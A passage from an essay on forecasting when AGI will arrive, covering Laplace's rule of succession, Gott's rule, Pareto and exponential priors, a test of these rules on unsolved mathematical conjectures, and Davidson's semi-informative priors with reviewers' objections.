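Applying the physical limit to the frontier makes more sense. Suppose C can be as high as 10^41 FLOP, but no training run can exceed 2 × 10^38. The chance of AGI within ten years is still 36 percent, since the frontier is far below the limit by then. But there is now a 19 percent chance that C is larger than any possible training run. At the maximum rate, 10^41 FLOP would take 500 years, so Karnofsky's expectation that developers could afford evolution's computation by 2100 would be wrong unless the physical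 limit is much higher than GATE's central figure. Better algorithms could still make AGI achievable by lowering C.

This version still needs an upper limit on C, and physics does not provide one. If that limit were 10^60 FLOP, the chance that C is out of reach would be 66 percent instead of 19.

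## Ignorance about years: Laplace's rule, Gott's rule and the Pareto distribution

A forecaster who can't find an upper endpoint for C without borrowing from biology could instead consider only how long people have been trying to build AGI. Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If nobody has built AGI yet, that makes about 70 years of failure. Laplace's rule can turn this run of failures into a probability without using any facts about brains or evolution.

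### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose we want to know how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Seeing three sunrises would not justify certainty about a fourth, even though the observed frequency would be 100 percent. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and applied the principle of indifference to p, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

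For AGI, let each year be a trial, and let p be the chance that researchers succeed in a given year if they haven't already. If we knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over the flat prior gives

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

To find the chance that the next m trials also fail, we divide the chance of n + m failures by the chance of n failures:

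P(m more failures after n failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for a record with no successes. You get the same answer if you add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then calculate the frequency of success. Forecasters call the imaginary trials virtual observations.

Davidson applied the rule at the start of 2020, after 64 years of failure. It gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a chance of 1 − 65/81, or about 20 percent, by 2036. The starting date makes a large difference. Counting from 1800, around the Industrial Revolution, lowers the chance by 2036 to 7 percent. Counting from 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as a brain has, raises it to 43 percent.

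### The length of a trial

Nothing about AI research makes a year the right length for a trial. If we use the formula with n = 0, as a forecaster would have done in 1956, the probability of AGI within the first ten years is 1 − 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of trials in ten years. One-year trials give 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent. One-month trials give 1 − 1/121, or 99.2 percent. Two-year trials, of which there are five, give 1 − 1/6, or 83.3 percent. Davidson's main text gives 83 percent for two-year trials, but a footnote gives 99.2 percent, which is the figure for one-month trials.

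This is the change-of-variable problem again. A flat prior over the monthly chance of success implies a prior over the yearly chance that is far from flat. The yearly chance exceeds 50 percent whenever the monthly chance exceeds 5.6 percent, so a forecaster with a flat prior over the monthly chance is 94 percent sure that a year of research is more likely than not to produce AGI.

These figures are also all far too high. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, yet the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, whatever its length. Davidson keeps the general method but chooses a much lower starting chance, based on the history of other technologies.

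After a long record of failure, the length of a trial matters much less. With one-month trials, Davidson's forecast for 2036 would be 1 − 769/961, which is still 20 percent. With two-year trials, it would be 19.5 percent. Forecasters who disagreed widely in 1956 would have nearly agreed by 2020, but their agreement doesn't show that a flat prior was a good starting point.

### A rule that doesn't need trials

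*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how the rule's answer depends on the length of a trial, using the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gives 11/21, or 52 percent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2.

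The same limit exists for any two lengths of time. Suppose T years have passed without success, and we divide them into N equal trials. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials, and Laplace's rule gives the chance that they all fail as

(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1).

As N grows, the two 1s stop mattering, and this approaches T/(T + t). The chance of success is therefore

P(success within t more years) = t/(T + t).

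This is the time-invariant rule. With T = 70 and t = 10, it gives a 12.5 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Laplace's original rule with one-year trials gives 12.3 percent.

Sevilla and Erdil also tried to reach the rule from scale invariance. In place of separate trials, they assumed that successes arrive at a constant average rate per year, λ. Since λ changes when we switch from years to months, they gave it a density proportional to 1/λ, by the same reasoning that leads to a log-uniform prior for C. If there have been S successes in T years, this prior gives the chance of no further success in the next t years as

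(1 + t/T)^(−S).

When S = 0, the formula gives a probability of 1, so a forecaster who has never seen a success must be certain of never seeing one. This happens because the 1/λ prior has an infinite total, and a period without success rules out high rates but leaves infinitely many OOMs of rates close to zero. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one virtual success, which gives T/(T + t) again.

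They acknowledge that the virtual success is artificial and makes low rates unlikely. Adding it amounts to replacing the log-uniform prior over λ with a flat one. A flat prior over a rate fails the strict standard of scale invariance, which requires the density to keep its height when the unit changes. Every power of λ, including the flat prior, meets the looser standard. Scale invariance alone therefore doesn't lead to the time-invariant rule.

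Their other derivation uses a simple version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to shorter computer programs. They consider only programs that print k zeros, for failures, and then ones forever. Writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits, and marking where the number ends takes about as many again. Since each extra digit halves a program's weight, the program for k gets a weight of about 1/k², which leads to the same rule. But the result depends on how we write k. With a code that is more compact for large numbers, the weight is close to 1/k, and the chance of success in the next ten years shrinks towards zero as we divide time into finer steps.

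These choices matter less when there are successes to count. Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 2010 and 2015. From these, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another by 2030 at 62 percent, while Laplace's rule with one-month trials gives 76 percent. Using fourteen earthquakes since 1906, they get 56 percent, and Laplace's rule with one-year trials gives about 60 percent. For AGI there are no successes, so the only one in the calculation is the virtual one. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when we have good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still too short to outweigh that reason.

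### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993, with an argument that involves no trials or rates. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He had no reason to think his visit came at a special time, so he assumed it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's existence.

Let r be the fraction of the total duration that has already passed. If T years have passed, the end comes within t more years exactly when the total is at most T + t, which means that r is at least T/(T + t). If r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

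1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

There is also a 50 percent chance that r lies between 1/4 and 3/4, in which case the Wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

Applied to AGI, Gott's rule treats the period of trying without success as the process that will end. After 70 years of trying, it gives a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives within the next 70. Gott's 95 percent range for the remaining time runs from 1/39 of the time elapsed to 39 times it, or from less than two years to more than 2,700. Sevilla and Erdil note that adding a virtual success has the same effect as assuming that an observer is equally likely to be looking at any point in time.

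The assumption can easily fail. A wedding guest who wonders how long the marriage will last is seeing it at its start, not at a random point. Similarly, people ask for AGI forecasts more often when AI is advancing quickly. If AI tends to advance quickly shortly before AGI, most forecasts will be made near the end of the wait, and Gott's rule will overestimate the time remaining. If people mostly ask during waves of premature excitement, the rule could underestimate it.

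### The Pareto distribution

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, argued for a broader family of distributions that includes this rule. They were forecasting when researchers will see a clear path to AGI and know how much further progress they need, not when AGI itself will arrive. They called this event "taxiing," as when a plane heads for the runway before takeoff. *New Paper*, the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as a change in what we know about AGI. The same mathematics applies to AGI, but a probability for taxiing can't be used as a probability for AGI.

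One of their arguments uses dimensional analysis, which restricts a formula by requiring its units to make sense. If the only length of time we know is T, the time people have already spent, then the chance that the total wait exceeds 2T can't depend on whether T is 70 years or 840 months. Let G(u) be the chance that the total wait is at least u times as long as the time so far. Doubling the wait and then tripling it multiplies it by six, so G(6) must equal G(2) × G(3). In general,

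G(uv) = G(u) × G(v).

Apart from constant functions, the only functions that never increase and satisfy this are powers, G(u) = u^(−α) with α greater than zero. This makes the total wait follow a Pareto distribution, the same distribution that economists use for large fortunes. The chance of success within t more years is

1 − (T/(T + t))^α.

The time-invariant rule is the case α = 1. Indifference to units doesn't imply α = 1, and the choice of α affects the forecast. With T = 70, the chance of AGI within ten years is 6.5 percent for α = 1/2, 12.5 percent for α = 1 and 23 percent for α = 2. The value 1/2 has a principled justification, since we get it by giving p the prior that Jeffreys's rule recommends for a fixed number of coin throws and then dividing time into ever shorter trials. That prior amounts to half a virtual success instead of a whole one.

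In the notation used for C, a Pareto distribution has a density proportional to x^(−k), where x is the total wait and k = 1 + α. The time-invariant rule has α = 1, so k = 2. It is the equivalent, for years instead of FLOP, of spreading probability evenly over 1/C, but with no upper endpoint. The log-uniform prior, k = 1, has α = 0, which gives no chance of success by any given date unless we add an upper endpoint.

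A Pareto distribution puts a lot of probability on both short and very long waits. If α = 1 and we have already waited 70 years, the median remaining wait is another 70 years, but there is a 12.5 percent chance that it is under ten years and a 10 percent chance that it is over 630. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 25 years puts the chance of a wait under ten years below 1 percent. MIRI quotes the paper's practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution favors "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed distribution with the same median would.

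### If the starting date should not matter

The Pareto distribution treats 1956 as a special date, and someone who knew nothing at all wouldn't know when people began trying. Imagine waking up with no knowledge of history and having to give the probability that AGI arrives in the next ten years. If you woke up a century later, still without AGI and still knowing nothing, it seems you should give the same answer. The chance of waiting at least s + t years must then be the chance of waiting at least s years multiplied by the chance of waiting at least t more. If H(t) is the chance of waiting at least t years,

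H(s + t) = H(s) × H(t).

The solutions are now exponentials, H(t) = e^(−λt), rather than powers. An exponential distribution is memoryless, so the chance of success in the next ten years is the same after one year of failure as after a thousand.

Suppose an exponential distribution and the time-invariant rule both give a median wait of 70 years from 2026. Their probabilities of AGI in the next ten years are fairly close, at 9.4 percent for the exponential distribution and 12.5 percent for the rule. If AGI has not arrived by 2126, the probability for the following decade is still 9.4 percent under the exponential distribution but has fallen to 5.6 percent under the rule. The two differ far more on very long waits. The probability of waiting more than 700 years is 0.1 percent under the exponential distribution and 9 percent under the rule.

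No distribution satisfies both demands. An exponential distribution needs a rate, such as 1 percent a year, and any rate is tied to a unit of time. If we instead spread probability over the possible rates, failures become evidence that the rate is low, and a flat spread leads back to t/(T + t). As with Bertrand's chord, the answer depends on which changes we think should make no difference. The sleeper's demand suits someone who doesn't know the history of AI, while a forecaster who knows it can learn from the 70 years but has to justify starting the count in 1956.

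### Years, orders of magnitude and operations

The time-invariant rule gives the same answer in years, months or seconds, which might seem to free it from the choice of variable. But it removes only the choice of unit. We still have to choose an input measure, the quantity in which we count effort towards AGI. If E is the effort so far and the next ten years will add ΔE, the rule becomes

P(AGI within ten years) = ΔE/(E + ΔE).

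Changing the unit multiplies E and ΔE by the same number, so the probability stays the same. Replacing years with another measure generally changes the ratio of ΔE to E.

In the running example, the frontier grows from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP over the next ten years, or five OOMs. If the largest run in 1956 used roughly 10^6 FLOP, the frontier has grown by about 21 OOMs since then.

| Input measure | Amount so far | Added in the next ten years | Probability of AGI within ten years |
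|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| OOMs of growth since 1956 | about 21 | 5 | 19% |
| FLOP in the largest run | 10^27 | about 10^32 | 99.999% |

The first two figures are fairly close because the frontier has grown roughly exponentially. If it grew by the same number of OOMs every year, past and future, counting OOMs would give the same figure as counting years. But it has grown by an average of 0.3 OOMs a year since 1956, and the example assumes 0.5 from now on, so the next decade contains more OOMs than an average past decade. At the 0.7 OOMs a year that Epoch AI measures, counting OOMs gives 25 percent, while counting years still gives 12.5 percent, as it would even if every laboratory closed for the next decade.

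Applied to FLOP, the rule is the same as spreading probability evenly over 1/C with no upper endpoint. It gives the same near-certainty, and the failures so far are equally strong evidence against it.

Other measures fall in between. When Davidson tested Laplace's rule with one researcher-year as the trial, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 20 to 71 percent, because the number of researchers has been growing quickly. For his own forecasts he counted percentage increases in computation and researcher-years rather than absolute increases. He argued that only percentage increases reflect deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of effort that AGI will take. This is a good reason to avoid counting FLOP, but it is the same kind of judgment as preferring log C to C, and it doesn't follow from the time-invariant rule.

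Gott's argument also depends on the choice of variable. A random moment between 1956 and AGI is probably not close to the end of that period, but a random operation from all those that developers perform before AGI almost certainly is, because nearly all the computation takes place in the last few years.

### A test on mathematical conjectures

We can't test these rules on AGI, which can arrive only once, but we can test them on a large set of other unsolved problems. The forecaster Nuño Sempere collected 206 mathematical conjectures and the approximate years they were posed in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*. The conjectures came from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of November 1, 2022 (Sempere 2022, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*).

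He treated each year since a conjecture's publication as a failed trial. A conjecture posed in 1970, for example, had survived 52 years by 2022, so Laplace's rule gave it a 1 in 54 chance of falling in the next year and a 5.4 percent chance of falling within three. He then simulated the whole set 10,000 times. The code, which Sempere published in *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, produced these predictions:

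| Years after November 2022 | Average number solved | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 |

Sempere planned to check the results at each of these dates and said a count outside the 99 percent range would make him more skeptical of applying the rule to arbitrary subjects. The predicted average was about 14 by December 2026, a little over four years in.

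Sempere does not appear to have published the three-year count, and nobody can judge the rule properly without checking all 206 conjectures. But the rate of solutions has clearly risen. Between November 2022 and the end of 2025, mathematicians settled at least seven well-known problems, including whether a single tile can cover the plane without ever repeating its pattern. In 2026 they settled at least a dozen, most of them with AI. Some of these problems may not be in Sempere's set, and some have parts that remain open, so a full count would involve some judgment.

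The problems solved with AI include some of the oldest and most famous. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that AI then settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. According to Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench*, a collection of open problems, GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. The Riemann hypothesis was 163 years old when Sempere started counting, so Laplace's rule gave it a 2.4 percent chance of being solved within four years.

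One such solution is weak evidence against the rule, since a few of the 206 unlikely events were bound to happen. The timing of solutions is more informative, because the rule predicts a falling pace but the actual pace rose sharply in the fourth year, when mathematicians gained a new way of attacking many conjectures at once. Sempere's averages imply 3.6 solutions a year for the first three years, 3.2 a year for the next two and 2.8 a year for the five after that. The predicted pace falls because, under the rule, each year that a conjecture survives is evidence that it is hard.

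This also means that Sempere's ranges are too narrow. His simulation treats whether each conjecture is solved as independent of the others, but the same AI models are applied to all of them, so a year with one surprising solution is likely to have several. The experiment is closer to one trial of how quickly mathematics advances than to 206 separate trials. The final count could still fall inside the predicted range because three slow years and one fast one happened to average out.

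Counting attempts instead of years is the obvious fix, but it can predict too many resolved conjectures. Suppose AI led to as many attempts on each conjecture in 2026 as in all earlier years together. The time-invariant rule would then predict that about half of the conjectures still open, or around 100, would be resolved that year. The true number is probably far lower, and the Goldbach, twin prime and Collatz conjectures were all still open in December. Many of the new attempts presumably repeat approaches that had already failed, so the number of ideas explored grows more slowly than the number of attempts.

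The 70 years without AGI since 1956 raise the same difficulty. Counting years gives 1960 as much weight as 2026, although the largest training run of 2026 used far more computation than all the runs of the 1960s together. Counting FLOP gives almost no weight to anything before the past few years. A sensible measure would give recent years more weight than early ones, but we can't infer how much more just from the fact that nobody has succeeded.

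## Semi-informative priors: adding a little knowledge to ignorance

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, which Davidson thought was far too high. He kept the rule's structure but added some general knowledge about research and invention, and called the result a semi-informative prior.

To decide which knowledge to allow, he imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one short report a year. Each report covers the number of AI researchers, how much computation they used, and whether anyone has built AGI. The forecaster knows how other fields of science and technology have fared, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

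### Four inputs and one formula

The framework treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, p. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the forecast
- the start of the effort, before which failures don't count
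- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year.

Suppose we add α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the record, instead of Laplace's one of each. Before the first trial, the frequency of success is α/(α + β), which is the first-trial probability. After n real failures it is α/(α + β + n). If we write γ for 1 divided by the first-trial probability, this becomes

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α).

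Here E(p) is the forecaster's probability that the next trial succeeds. Laplace's rule is the case γ = 2 and α = 1, which gives 1/(n + 2).

Davidson's main example has a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and trials of one year. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. If that year failed too, the chance for the following year would be 1/365, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

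363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

or 95.8 percent, which leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The 64 failures lower the estimate very little. Without them, the chance of success within 16 years would have been 5.1 percent. Davidson concluded that a long record of failure is a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely in the near future. A forecaster who puts the chance by 2036 at 1 percent must have expected, before anyone started working on AGI, that it would probably take many centuries.

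With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within t more years after T years of failure simplifies to

t/(γ − 1 + T + t).

This is the time-invariant rule, t/(T + t), with γ − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. For a forecaster in 2026, adding 299 imaginary years to the 70 real ones gives 369, which lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 12.5 to 2.6 percent. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the imaginary years.

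### Where the 1/300 comes from

The same input also solves the problem of trial length. Suppose a forecaster thinks a field like AI has a 25 percent chance of reaching its goal in its first century. With one virtual success, this requires a first-trial probability of 1/301 if a trial is a year, or 1/3,601 if a trial is a month. Either way, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 3.2 percent. Trial length stops mattering because the forecaster has fixed the probability for the whole century, and shorter trials only divide that century into more parts.

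The 25 percent can't come from ignorance, so Davidson took it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one he wanted to forecast. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the failed fields missing from this list, he took 25 percent in a century, or about 1/300 a year, as a conservative estimate and 1/50 a year as an optimistic one. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he used the same comparison to favor at least a 5 percent chance of AGI within the first 50 years of effort.

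Other comparisons mostly set upper limits. If every field now trying to build a transformative technology had a high chance of success, we should expect several such technologies each decade, which seems too many. This suggested a limit of 1/100, or perhaps 1/300. Inventions that have transformed work and society are also rare. Davidson assumed there have been two in history and put the limit at 1/130. The research group AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson thought the data on conjectures were the best he had but the least relevant to AGI.

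Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. These numbers again rest on analogies, this time with other research fields and inventions instead of brains and evolution. The new analogies are better in one respect, because each involves people working towards a goal for a known length of time, while the length of a childhood is no evidence of how long research takes. They are also much vaguer. Davidson called all his arguments from them "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

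### The inputs that matter less

With a low first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes has only a small effect on the forecast. Davidson chose the number by asking how much a forecaster should learn from failure. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without AGI. The chance for the next year falls to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one and 1/105 with ten. He thought the fall to 1/105 was too small and the fall to 1/600 too large, since 50 failures would not greatly surprise someone who expected a 1 percent chance each year. He preferred a value between 0.5 and 1. In the main example, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

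Once the real failures far outnumber the imaginary ones, the forecast approaches a Pareto forecast with the same α. As α grows without limit, the forecaster learns less and less from each failure, and the forecast approaches the discrete version of the memoryless exponential distribution.

The starting date also loses much of its influence. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles Laplace's forecast for 2036, but raises the forecast in the main example only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and starting then would lower the forecast to 0.2 percent if every year counted equally. If we instead weight each year by its economic growth, the whole period before 1956 counts for only 220 modern years, and the forecast is 2.7 percent.

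### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year counts the same however many people work on AI during it. To account for growth in the field, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in total researcher-years so far or, alternatively, as a 1 percent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system.

One of his two reasons for counting percentage increases was that treating each researcher-year as a trial led to a result he found unreasonable. If the field kept growing exponentially, each new year would add the same fraction to all previous effort, so the forecaster would see the same chance of success in the next year after a thousand years of failure as after fifty.

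His other reason comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. In the model, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

where φ measures how much past progress speeds up further progress, or slows it down if φ is negative. Data on research in the twentieth century suggest that φ is less than 1. In that case A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. If φ is 1/2, for example, A is proportional to R², and 1 percent more research always improves technology by about 2 percent.

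To link technology to AGI, Davidson also had to assume that each 1 percent improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI. The log-uniform prior rests on the same intuition. Jones's model relates research to technology, but it does not justify measuring the distance to AGI in percentages.

The resulting prior is still not quite log-uniform, since each OOM that fails lowers the chance for the next one instead of raising it.

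Davidson found the first-trial probability for researcher-years by assuming that his reference classes described fields growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11 percent, so each year counted as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure then count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. This gives a forecast of 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent.

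For computation, he also needed a way to convert between research and computing. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation, and total AI research roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation, which gave a forecast of about 10 percent.

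His central estimate for computation is higher, at 15 percent, because he averaged this result with those of three other models that use biological figures. The lifetime model assumes a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computation as a brain does in 30 years, the evolution model assumes the same chance for the computation used in evolution, and the third is his log-uniform model. The evolution model gives a higher forecast than the lifetime model, although it assumes that AGI is harder. This is partly because GPT-3 had nearly reached the lifetime figure by 2020 without producing AGI, which counted heavily against the lifetime model. The evolution model also starts counting much later, so it includes few failures.

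The table shows Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036, as of 2020.

| Trials counted in | Low | Central | High | High, with a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Changing the input measure nearly quadruples the central estimate. That change is small compared with the jump to near certainty when we apply the time-invariant rule to FLOP instead of years. Counting percentage increases prevents that jump, and low first-trial probabilities keep all the estimates low.

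### The spending forecast

The computation estimates depend on how much developers will spend. Davidson used the same two figures for the most expensive training run by 2036 as in his log-uniform model, a conservative $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. He used $1 billion for his final forecast.

Developers passed the conservative figure within three years. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Companies rarely publish training costs, but we can roughly estimate GPT-6 Astra's from its 10^27 FLOP. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. If the price has fallen steadily on that schedule, it was about a sixth of its 2020 level in 2026, and the run cost about $2.7 billion. If the whole hundredfold fall has already happened, the run cost about $150 million. Spending therefore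 passed his conservative assumption at least ten years early and may well have passed the central one, but it remains far below $100 billion.

The amount of computation matters more to the forecast than its cost. At Davidson's 2036 price, $1 billion buys about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which the frontier in the running example reaches in 2028. Even under the aggressive assumption, the total is only 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP, which the frontier reaches in 2032. But the example's 10^32 FLOP in 2036 would cost about $15 trillion at Davidson's price, so the example requires computation to become cheaper much faster than he expected.

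An error of this size does limited damage because the framework counts computation in percentage increases. In the version without biological figures, raising the largest budget from $100 million to $100 billion raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 7 to 13 percent. In the running example, that version's first-trial probability is equivalent to about 27 imaginary OOMs of failure, on top of the 21 real ones since 1956. The next five OOMs then have a probability of 5/(27 + 21 + 5), or about 9 percent, compared with 36 percent under the log-uniform prior.

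### Mixing the measures

In his central forecast, Davidson gave each of the three measures a starting weight of 30 percent and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Biological figures account for 25 of the 30 points on computation. These weights gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. A cautious set of inputs, with no weight on computation and 20 percent on impossibility, gave 1 percent by 2036 and 5 percent by 2100. An aggressive set gave 18 and 35 percent. The forecasts for 2100 assume that spending stops rising after 2036 and that the number of researchers grows more slowly.

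He set the weights by intuition but updated them on the failures up to 2020. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. If 1/10 was right, there was only a 12 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020, so the weight on 1/10 falls from 33 to 7 percent. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent without the update.

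Because of this updating, a higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower forecast. If a forecaster starts with 20 percent on AGI being impossible and 80 percent on a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures raise the weight on impossibility to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent. If the first-trial probability is 1/10 instead, the weight on impossibility rises to 67 percent and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 5.9 percent.

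An Epoch AI review of forecasting models rated Davidson's the best of those that take an outside view, which rely on comparable cases and ignore the details of AI. It also found that such models tend to predict later dates. Cotra's report has a median of 2052, while Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that Davidson's median falls after 2100.

Some of this difference comes from the evidence Davidson excluded. In 2021 he thought that including it would lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI systems were far from matching people at most tasks. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. In 2026, when people seriously disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, the same kind of evidence more plausibly raises the forecast. The isolated forecaster wouldn't know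 about that disagreement, only that another year had passed without AGI.

### Why the framework can't use an upper endpoint

These priors have long tails, which makes them unsuitable for anyone who is fairly sure that some amount of computation would be enough. In Davidson's example, a forecaster knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and is 90 percent sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each order of magnitude is a trial and there is one virtual success, the first trial must have a 31 percent chance of success for the first 20 to have a 90 percent chance of including one. The probability of AGI then reaches 57 percent by 10^23 FLOP and 80 percent by 10^29.

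A long tail keeps a lot of probability above any limit, so the prior can leave just 10 percent above 10^40 only by putting most of the rest near the start, even though the forecaster never claimed that AGI was likely to be easy. Greater confidence in the limit shifts even more probability to the start. If the forecaster is 95 percent sure of the limit, the first OOM gets 49 percent. A log-uniform prior with 10 percent set aside for values above the limit gives the first OOM 4.5 percent. Davidson recommends that prior to anyone who trusts an endpoint.

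### Objections to the trials

The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, which makes them hard to find even for readers who trust the authors. The paper he reviewed assumes, among other things, that inventing AGI resembles a series of independent trials with constant odds. This assumption is easy to find but also easy to doubt, because research builds on earlier research and nobody could have built AGI in 1957.

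Davidson agreed that the assumption is false and tested what happens without it. If AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, success in the early years is very unlikely. Holding the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent therefore makes success more likely in the later years of that century. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two breakthroughs and to 6.9 percent with a hundred.

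These figures assume that the forecaster has no idea how many breakthroughs remain. If we know that some are still missing, the forecast can fall sharply. In another of his examples, which uses Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent with one breakthrough left, 4 percent with two and 0.8 percent with three. A skeptic who can name three missing breakthroughs and show that they are independent has a strong argument for a low forecast. Both conditions are hard to meet, since progress on one problem in AI often helps with others.

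In an appendix, Davidson defends the framework more generally, arguing that it can be treated without trials, as a probability curve over the total effort AGI will take. He expects any other reasonable curve to change the forecast by less than a factor of two if it has the same starting odds and responds to failure in a similar way. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, an exponential curve gives a 5.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and a flat one gives 5.3 percent.

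He makes an exception for curves that single out the years from 2020 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely, but he thinks nobody starting from deep uncertainty could justify one. But a forecaster who expects C to be around 10^30 FLOP will single out the early 2030s after looking at the growth of frontier compute. So the defense works only against critics who also claim to know very little about C.

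Another of the report's academic reviewers objected to expressing this much uncertainty as a single probability. The reviewer preferred to keep several weighted distributions and choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. Davidson illustrated the difference with a choice about whether to invest in AI safety. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Suppose AGI is near according to one of five equally weighted distributions. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximizes expected value does not invest. But the most we could regret is 1 if we invest and 2 if we don't, so someone who follows the reviewer's rule invests. Davidson replied that comparing such rules would take a much more ambitious report, and that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis.

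### Objections to the reference classes

Reviewers also proposed other comparisons, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. People pursued most of these for centuries without success, which suggests a much lower first-trial probability. Davidson answers that experts regard AGI as feasible and that a serious scientific field is trying to build it, neither of which is true of teleportation. This is a good reason to reject the most pessimistic comparisons, but it relies on expert opinion about AI, which a forecaster in complete ignorance would not have.

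His more general reply is to use several reference classes without relying heavily on any one. This still leaves a wide range of forecasts. He thought a first-trial probability below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify, and with yearly trials these limits give forecasts for 2036 of 0.5 and 12 percent. Epoch AI considers the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of the framework.

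Hindsight may also have biased the first-trial probability, which is supposed to describe what a sensible person would have believed in 1956, when some of the field's founders were very optimistic. Davidson chose it more than sixty years later, and he has acknowledged that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range. If it did, he counted the same failures twice, once in choosing the probability and again in updating it, and his forecasts are too low.

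## From a prior on compute to a date

In the simplest version of Davidson's framework, each trial is a calendar year, so the forecast already gives dates. A forecaster who starts from a prior over the training requirement, C, must also estimate when the frontier will pass each value of C. This estimate can change the forecast as much as the prior does.

### From orders of magnitude to years

For any prior over C,

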